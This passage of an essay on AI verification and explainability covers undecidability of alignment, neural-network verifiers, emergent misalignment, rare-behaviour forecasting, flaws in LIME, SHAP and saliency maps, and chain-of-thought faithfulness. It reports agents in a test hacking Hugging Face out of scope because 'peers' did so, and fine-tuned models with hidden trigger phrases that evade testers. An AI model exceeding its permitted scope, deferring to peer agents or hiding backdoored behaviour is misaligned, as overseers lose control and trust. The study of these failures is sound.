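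In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that the safety of a fixed, finite system can in principle be checked at one moment. But he argues that if the system can rewrite itself, a safety certificate covers only the version that was checked, and no algorithm can determine in general whether the system will still be safe after the next rewrite. He concludes that safety can be certified to last only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving.

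A developer does not have to judge every possible rewriting, however, because it can accept the changes it can verify and refuse all others, including many that would have been harmless. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, which seems fair. He and Melo and colleagues then disagree about how useful a restricted system could be, and that disagreement cannot be settled by computability theory.

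It is disputed whether Rice's theorem applies to all the properties people care about. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, develops a separate formalism for traits such as being contained or moral. He finds that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible.

### Problems too large to solve

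Checking every possible input can be impossible in practice even when the number of inputs is finite. If a language model recognises 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. A computer that tried a billion prompts a second would need 10⁴¹ seconds, which is more than 10²³ times the age of the universe. The bank has a similar problem, because a form with 30 entries and ten possible values for each allows 10³⁰ applications. Checking them all at the same rate would take over 2,000 times the age of the universe.

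Verifiers are programs that prove properties of neural networks without trying inputs one by one. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once a verifier fixes which units are "on" and which are "off", the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) showed that probably no verifier can be fast in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a question about a ReLU network, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

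Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution (here, an input that makes the network misbehave) is quick, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case, and most experts believe no such method exists. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an even worse result for an idealised kind of transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. He also notes that these results describe the worst case and do not show that every network is hard to verify.

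Katz and colleagues tested their own method on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks have 300 units each, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns, but the solver did not need to visit them all. Modern tools rule out most patterns by calculating limits on what each layer can produce. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a network compute:

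y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

z = y₁ + y₂

The crudest method tracks only ranges. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z must lie between −4 and 4. A better method keeps track of the formulas, so x₂ cancels, leaving z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Only the second method is precise enough to prove, for example, that z never exceeds 3. When even the better limits are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with a particular unit on and the other with it off, and calculate new limits for each. Repeated splitting always gives an answer eventually, but the number of cases can double each time.

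Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For the following year, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 separate problems. The networks include these:

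| Network | Parameters | What a tool has to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's known rewordings gets the same class |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | The turn advice has a stated property over given ranges of five inputs |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its class when every pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
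| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its class when between one pixel and all of them change |

Research groups and companies, including some of the competing teams, proposed these problems, and the tools do not necessarily solve them all. The transformers are tiny because their proposers cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. Language models are thousands of times larger than the biggest network on the list. Memory also limits verification, since Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one very wide layer can take up four gigabytes before a verifier starts, though they also show how to spread the load over several processors.

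The sentence classifiers show how narrow a proof can be. One must recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that reads those numbers. A new way of asking the question might produce numbers outside the region the proof covers.

Such narrow proofs could still be valuable to the bank. Competition problems already include monotonicity, the requirement that a higher input never leads to a lower output. A verifier might prove that, for all applicants within stated ranges, a higher income never lowers the score. The prison network that Zerilli describes, with 1,360 weights, is smaller than most networks in the competition. So experts can sometimes know important facts about all of a small model's future outputs without understanding how the model works. Chatbots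 are harder to verify, both because they are larger and because a verifier can only check properties stated in mathematical form, and "gives no dangerous advice" has no such form.

### Changes that come after testing

Even a perfect proof about a fixed model does not cover what people may later do with it, such as connecting it to new tools or training it further. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers who retrain a system every few weeks may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

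Other agents can also change what a system does. Großmann discusses an attack in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A tester who ran that agent alone might never have seen this behaviour. Großmann concludes that alignment does not generally compose, meaning that individually well-behaved systems can form a harmful group. For the same reason, the plan to build systems from verified parts works only if each way of combining the parts preserves the verified property, and nobody has shown this for language-model agents that read each other's messages.

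Further training, or fine-tuning, can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the new model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, showed the same effect about 5 per cent of the time.

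Training on secure code did not lead to misaligned answers, and neither did training on insecure code when the user had said it was for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed it as safe.

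The researchers had not been looking for this effect. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results very surprising. Later work made the effect less mysterious. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40 per cent of the models' responses were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse it.

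A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples today should expect problems well beyond the subject of those examples. Nobody foresaw this in 2024, but since developers can predict it now, it was foreseeable in principle. This is little help to someone who has to approve a system now, because she does not know which effects researchers will discover next year.

### Learning opacity

Understanding training might help us foresee such effects. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use *learning opacity* to mean our lack of understanding of how a network's weights develop during training. The term is broader than Søgaard's *training-opacity*, which covers only how the data led to the final parameters.

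Training changes each weight in small steps:

new weight = old weight − ε · (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here ε sets the size of the step. The slope depends on the current values of all the other weights, which change at the same time. Stein and Raidl compare this feedback with predators and prey, where each population limits the other. They also compare training with systems in which a small difference at the start grows large. In one standard formula for population growth, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), starting at 0.51 gives 0.53 after ten steps, but starting at 0.52 gives 0.996.

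Similarly, in one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned its task when its initial weights came from one random distribution but failed to learn at all when they came from another that differed in a single parameter. They admit it is debatable whether that difference is small.

Unlike weather forecasters, who cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, developers have the complete code, data and starting weights, so in principle they can repeat a training run. But Stein and Raidl argue that developers cannot tell even roughly what a choice will lead to without carrying it out. For example, Betley and colleagues chose all 6,000 examples themselves but learned of the effect only by questioning the finished model.

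Learning opacity makes it hard to predict what a training run will produce, but testing the trained model can still reveal how it behaves. A bank that retrains its loan model each month cannot deduce the new model's behaviour from the new data, so it has to test every version.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Testing can easily miss dangerous behaviour that is rare. A developer might try a few thousand requests before release and see nothing wrong, but users will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating what will happen at the larger scale.

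Jones and colleagues first choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and collect a sample of requests. For each request, they estimate the probability p that an answer from the model would show the behaviour, rather than just recording whether one answer does. When the behaviour is producing a specific text, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. This lets them measure probabilities far too small to show up in a sample of answers.

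Next they look at the highest values of p. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a pattern for this part of the distribution. If each p is converted to a score s = −log(−log p), the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above s should fall roughly along a straight line as s increases:

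log(share above s) ≈ b − a · s

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for Q(n) gives:

−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−1/a), where c = e^(−b/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log Q by the same factor. The researchers fit the line to the highest-scoring requests in the test and extend it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test of 1,000 requests gives Q(100) as one in a billion and Q(1,000) as one in a million. Then −log Q (base 10) falls from 9 to 6, or to two-thirds of its value, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 4 at 10,000 requests, 2.67 at 100,000 and 1.78 at a million. The worst request in a million would then produce the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time. A tester who put each of the original 1,000 requests to the model once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

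Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of requests. The behaviours they forecast included giving dangerous chemical instructions and making power-seeking choices. The forecasts remained useful for up to a thousand times as many requests as the original test contained, and most were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. An error of that size matters if the forecast is 100 dangerous answers a year, because the true number could be 10 or 1,000, but such a forecast is still much better than no estimate.

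The method assumes that users will send requests like those in the test, which is false of people who deliberately search for a way to make the model misbehave. It also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. This would be false if the model had a secret trigger phrase like the one in Betley and colleagues' experiment, since no request in an ordinary sample would contain the phrase or hint at its effect. The model and its tools must also stay the same. Finally, somebody has to choose which behaviour to measure in advance, and a team checking a coding assistant for insecure code would have had no reason to measure how often it recommends enslaving humanity.

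### What nobody can know

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than people, even if they know its goals. Anyone who could always predict a chess champion's next move could play as well as the champion. The argument is persuasive for a person working unaided, but less so for someone who can run a copy of the system on the same input and see what it does. It also does not rule out less specific predictions, since a weak player can be confident that the champion will win and will make only legal moves.

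People who approve a system mostly need these less specific predictions. The bank does not need to know each of next year's scores, and it may be able to prove that no score will ever fall because an applicant's income rose. Müller's argument, extended to behaviour, is therefore weak when the model is small and has a fixed form, and the requirement is precise. The bank may still worry that lending conditions will change and make an accurate model inaccurate, but that uncertainty is more about the economy than about the model.

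Developers cannot justifiably promise that an assistant will never do serious harm if it accepts any text and acts through other software. Nobody can check all the inputs or write down all the behaviours to be excluded, and the assistant's tools, its training and the other agents it meets will change. These difficulties are more serious than Rice's theorem, which would not apply if the system were limited to a fixed number of steps. Developers may be able to say that, on requests like those they tested, a specified kind of failure will occur at roughly a certain rate for as long as the system stays as it is.

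## Do feature scores and counterfactuals describe the model correctly?

The best-known post-hoc methods for explaining a model's decision, such as a bank's refusal, are LIME, SHAP, gradient-based heat maps and counterfactual search. They can produce different explanations of the same refusal, even though explaining a past decision should be easier than predicting what the model will do next year.

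Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants who have a low income or have defaulted on a loan before. It returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. One applicant has both a low income and a past default, so the model returns 1. This rule is simple enough to understand without XAI, so we can use it to check whether each method describes the model correctly.

### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. The procedure has five steps:

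1. Describe the case as a row of switches. On a loan form, a switch is on if an entry keeps the applicant's value and off if a neutral value replaces it. In a text each switch is a word, and in a photograph it is a patch of similar pixels that the program can grey out.
2. Make variants of the case by turning off switches at random.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
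5. Choose a small number of switches and fit a linear formula g to the model f, minimising the sum of weight · (f − g)² over all the variants.

The loan example has two switches and therefore only four variants, so we can try them all. The model returns 1 for every variant except the one with both switches off. If each switch turned off halves a variant's weight, the best fit is:

refusal ≈ 0.44 + 0.33 · (low income) + 0.33 · (past default)

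Each feature gets a score of 0.33, but the score depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If all four variants count equally, the scores rise to 0.5. If turning off each switch cuts a variant's weight to a tenth, they fall to 0.09.

The formula also gives 0.78 for an applicant with only one of the two problems, whom the model would definitely refuse. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

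Babic and colleagues call LIME's output a rationalisation, partly because the formula that explains one applicant's refusal would differ for another applicant. A linear formula can match a curved model near one point but not everywhere. This is a fair warning against treating a local explanation as a global one, though LIME is designed to be accurate only locally. The loan example is more troubling because the formula is inaccurate for the cases most similar to the applicant's, which are the ones she would ask about to learn what to change.

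### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff or cost. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with two people, Alice and Bob, who share a 20-dollar taxi. If Alice calls the taxi, it costs 10 dollars, and Bob adds another 10 by joining. If Bob calls it, it costs 15 because his passenger rating is worse, and Alice adds 5. The Shapley value averages each person's added cost over the two orders, so Alice's share is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50.

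SHAP divides a model's output among its features in the same way. Let F be the set of all features. For any subset S, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from a baseline, such as the bank's past customers. The score of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which the features in S come before i and the rest come after it. The second bracket is the difference made by adding i to S.

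The baseline is a customer with neither a low income nor a past default, whom the model approves. If we add the low income first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and adding the default then changes nothing. If we add the default first, it accounts for the whole rise, and the low income adds nothing. Each feature's score is its average contribution across the two orders, (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

These scores are correct by SHAP's definition. They add up to 1, the difference between this applicant's result and the baseline customer's, and they are equal for two equally damaging facts. But changing either fact alone does not change the result. An applicant who reads that her low income contributed 0.5 to the refusal might take a second job, apply again and be refused again.

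Suppose the model refuses only applicants who have *both* problems. The first feature we add makes no difference and the second changes the decision, so each again scores 0.5. But under this model, the second job would have got her the loan. Two models can therefore produce the same Shapley scores even though an applicant would need different advice under each.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that split an output into a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a feature that is missing from the case scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof makes Shapley values a natural choice for dividing up an output, but none of the properties concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something.

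The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a customer with a good income but a past default, both of the applicant's features score 0, because the model would have refused that customer too. A form with 30 entries has more than a billion subsets of entries, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, does this with a regression like LIME's but uses different weights.

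### Gradient-based heat maps

For images, developers often calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A heat map then colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

A yes-or-no rule has no useful slopes, so let a and d run from 0 to 1, where a measures how far the applicant's income falls short and d how serious her past default was. A smooth version of the first loan model is:

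refusal = a + d − a · d

The slope with respect to a is 1 − d. For our applicant d is 1, so the slope is 0, and the slope with respect to the default is also 0. These slopes are correct, because a small change to either feature alone would make no difference. But a heat map of this refusal would be blank, although both features count against her.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging each feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the case, then multiplying that average by the change in the feature. In the loan example, the slope falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the line, so each feature again gets 0.5.

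Other variants are designed to produce cleaner heat maps. SmoothGrad averages the heat maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network and sets negative slopes to zero at each ReLU unit. Grad-CAM uses slopes at the network's last convolutional layer, whose units respond to whole regions of the image.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a different output. For a form x that the bank refused, it looks for the approved form x′ that minimises distance(x, x′). If the entries are yes-or-no facts, a program can try changing each entry alone, then every pair, and so on. A form with 30 such entries has 30 single changes, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If the entries are numbers and the model is a neural network, the program can instead calculate how the output changes with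 each entry and use these slopes to adjust the entries little by little until the output crosses the cut-off, with a penalty for moving far from the original form.

In the loan example, no single change would get the loan approved, so the search returns two changes together. The bank would have approved her if she had had a higher income and no past default. This explanation is true and answers her question. A program that changes one feature at a time and keeps whichever change helps most could get stuck here, because neither change helps by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues found that, for the same reason, a procedure of this kind did badly at identifying the important features of decision trees.

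If a bank's model refuses only applicants who have both a low income and a past default, changing either one would lead to approval. The distance measure used to choose a counterfactual determines which change the applicant hears about. She might be told that she would have been approved without the past default, which she cannot change. A counterfactual also describes the model as it is now, and the bank may have retrained it by the time she has raised her income.

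The methods give these results for the two loan models:

| Method | Refuses if either problem is present | Refuses only if both are present |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with each switch turned off halving the weight | 0.33 each | 0.67 each |
| SHAP | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Gradient, smooth version | 0 each | 1 each |
| Integrated Gradients, smooth version | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Smallest change that leads to approval | Both | Either one |

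None of these entries is a miscalculation. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, however, cannot distinguish the two models.

### What a score reveals about changed inputs

The problem extends beyond yes-or-no rules. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

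Suppose a model uses only income, and gives our applicant a 0.6 chance of approval and baseline customers 0.4 on average. A complete method must then give her income a score of 0.2, the difference between the two. The score is the same whether the chance of approval is rising or falling at her level of income. Earning more could therefore lower her chance despite the positive score, and income can still affect the model's output when its score is zero.

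The theorem extends this to models with many features. Take any two ways the model might respond to small changes in one feature, such as rising and falling. If the family of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model of each kind with the same score, because differences far from the case can cancel the differences near it. Now consider any test that uses only the score to decide whether the output is falling. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects a falling output, and its specificity is the chance that it raises no false alarm, each taken for the least favourable model. Then:

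sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

The theorem applies only under certain conditions. The feature must take more than a few values, so the theorem does not cover the yes-or-no loan rule, although that rule shows the same problem. The baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. The family of models must also be flexible enough, as reasonably large neural networks are. Linear models are not, and for them these methods identify the effect of each feature correctly.

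The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't show whether the scores work for the models that developers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded which direction raised the output. They then checked whether the scores predicted that direction and which features the output was sensitive to.

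SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some datasets of numerical records. No method clearly beat guessing on images. This result may matter less in practice because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people looking at a heat map judge whole regions.

People do draw conclusions that the theorem gives reason to doubt. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival. The criteria may have had no effect, but the scores alone could not establish that.

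A more reliable method is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials within a distance δ can detect a response of size ε with probability:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L · δ))ⁿ

The procedure never reports a response where there is none. If L is 1 and we want to detect a response of 0.01 to changes of up to 0.05, five trials succeed about 92 per cent of the time. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several features may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 trials would give a success rate of over 90 per cent.

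### Heat maps of randomised networks

A heat map that explains a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working from the last layer back to the first. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when no trained weights remained.

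Randomising the model's last layers scrambled the positive and negative scores from Integrated Gradients almost immediately, but the picture still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Someone judging by eye could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that the labels had no real relation to the images, and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

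Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network might respond mainly to it. They designed tasks for which they knew the right answer. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first of two groups. Guided Backpropagation correctly highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones.

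This reply shows that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the model, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the original heat maps. If a trained and an untrained network produce nearly the same map of a digit, a developer cannot use the map to tell whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also point out that passing the test proves little, since both methods they examined passed their version of it.

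### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy favoured refusal according to one method and approval according to another.

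The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets. Disagreement varied greatly. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001 on photographs.

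Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports the same pattern in credit models. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank required to give its "main reason" for a refusal could therefore change the reason it gave by switching between SHAP and LIME.

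Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they can measure different things. In the loan example, the gradient gives 0, which is the effect of a small change now, while SHAP gives 0.5, which is the feature's fair share of the difference from the baseline. Methods can also agree without answering the user's question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give 0.5, and either score would mislead the applicant.

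Sometimes the explanations change because the model has changed. *Signal or noise?* repeatedly trained networks to classify heart traces, using the same data each time and varying only the random starting point. All the networks performed well, but their heat maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Each map may still be faithful to its own network, because networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Suppose a bank records both an applicant's income and the tax she paid, which rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies on income and another a model that relies on tax, so faithful explanations of the two models must differ.

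*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. An auditor who wants to know what one bank's model did should accept this instability, but a doctor who wants to know which part of a heart trace indicates disease should not trust a single map of feature scores.

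The way developers encode the data can affect the scores too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports experiments that sorted numerical inputs into bands. With three bands, about 5 per cent of SHAP's total score typically moved between features, enough to reorder those in the middle of the ranking. Using five or more bands changed LIME's scores no more than rerunning LIME did. The most important features stayed the same under both methods, which should reassure readers who look only at the top three.

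### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers would like to settle these disagreements by measuring which explanation is most faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares several such measures and finds that they conflict. Two of them are easy to apply to the loan example. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the output when we remove the features an explanation names, and a large drop means the explanation counts as faithful. *Sufficiency* is the drop when we keep only those features, and the explanation counts as faithful if this drop is small.

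The same explanation can be perfectly faithful by one measure and completely unfaithful by another. Suppose the explanation is "the bank refused her because of her low income". If we remove the low income, the model still refuses her because of the default, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result. If we keep the low income and remove the default, the model still refuses her, so sufficiency is also 0, which is the best possible result for that measure. Under the model that refuses only applicants with both problems, the results are reversed.

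Other measures favour particular methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test of whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Every complete method, including SHAP, passes this test automatically. For images, a common test deletes pixels in order of importance and records how fast the output falls. The tester has to replace the deleted pixels with, for example, black, blur or noise, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects which method scores best.

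These measures serve as substitutes because nobody knows the correct scores for most real models. *XAI-Units* (2025) makes this point and proposes testing explanation methods the way programmers test software, with unit tests, small cases that have a known right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on LIME. They trained two types of simple model to classify reviews of books and DVDs using at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but a method can pass such tests and still fail on a large network.

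Researchers can also check feature scores in a large network by changing its internal features and measuring the effect on the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the effects of changing 116 internal features of a language model with those features' SHAP scores. The scores correlated weakly with the size of the effect (about 0.26), and their correlation with its direction was close to zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

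A score can also describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Suppose regular pay predicts whether people repay a loan and bonuses do not, but the application form records total income and bonuses. A good model subtracts the bonus from the total to recover regular pay. The bonus will then get a substantial score because the model uses it, even though it has no connection with repayment on its own. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to such variables. The paper treats this as a failure, and it is one for a user who wants to learn about borrowers, but the score is correct for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses.

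### Finding faults during development

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that many of the failures come from using a score to answer a question it was not designed for. Suzuki and Wang (2026) note in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that existing methods are not designed to describe a large system's behaviour completely. A developer looking for faults needs only a hint about where to look, which she can check afterwards.

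Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether online forum messages were about Christianity or atheism. It correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects but without these headers, the classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time.

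When the researchers removed many of these misleading words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages but fell to 88.6 per cent on the forum messages. A developer who looked only at the usual test results would have chosen the worse classifier. People with no training in machine learning also produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages. They read LIME's explanations of ten messages at a time and marked words that seemed irrelevant, in three rounds that took about 11 minutes in total.

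The wolf and husky classifier that Zerilli discusses comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

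This experiment had no comparison group, and some students might have thought of snow simply because the researchers asked them the same questions twice. The fault was also unusually easy to see. It would be harder to notice a model that combines several harmless-looking entries into a substitute for ethnicity, and a developer who wants to hide a model's bias can manipulate the explanations so that the model looks unbiased.

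Still, a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can paste snow behind a husky and check whether the classification changes. The loan applicant can't run such an experiment. If the bank gives her two scores of 0.5, she can't tell whether a higher income alone would be enough, though the bank could find out by rerunning its model with only her income changed.

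## Are a language model's stated reasons its real reasons?

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole application and writes out its reasoning before recommending a refusal. Instead of two scores of 0.5, the applicant can now read that her income is low for the loan she wants, that she defaulted two years ago, and that together these make repayment unlikely. Step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer is called a *chain of thought*.

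Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a question about a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically writes that it needs the third side, calculates √(25 + 144) = 13, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm, and the reader can check every line.

Such text looks like the explanation that users want. It is usually short, uses ordinary language, and gives the kind of reasons a loan officer would give. It also seems to meet Graff's objection that users cannot get answers to further questions from a table of feature scores. If the applicant asks why an old default still matters, the model will write a sensible reply. Many researchers rely on these texts too. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, and 21.7 per cent, including 14 of the 35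 medical papers, were classified as making claims that would fail if the text misdescribed the model's reasoning.

But the model generates its reasoning just as it generates the recommendation, and that reasoning can fail as an explanation in two ways. It may leave out something that helped determine the answer. If the applicant's surname counted against her and the text mentions only her income and default, the text is incomplete even if everything in it is true, and it hides her best ground for complaint. The reasoning may also describe a process that did not take place, as when the refusal was already determined before the model generated an argument for it. The applicant may then use her appeal to contest a step that made no difference.

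Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Each step must matter to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step is idle.
- The answer must depend on the reasoning. Suppose the triangle question includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 without mentioning the hint. The geometry in its text is correct but did not produce the answer.
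- The text must include every important cause, though not every internal computation.
- The reasoning must be sound by the relevant standards, such as logic or law.

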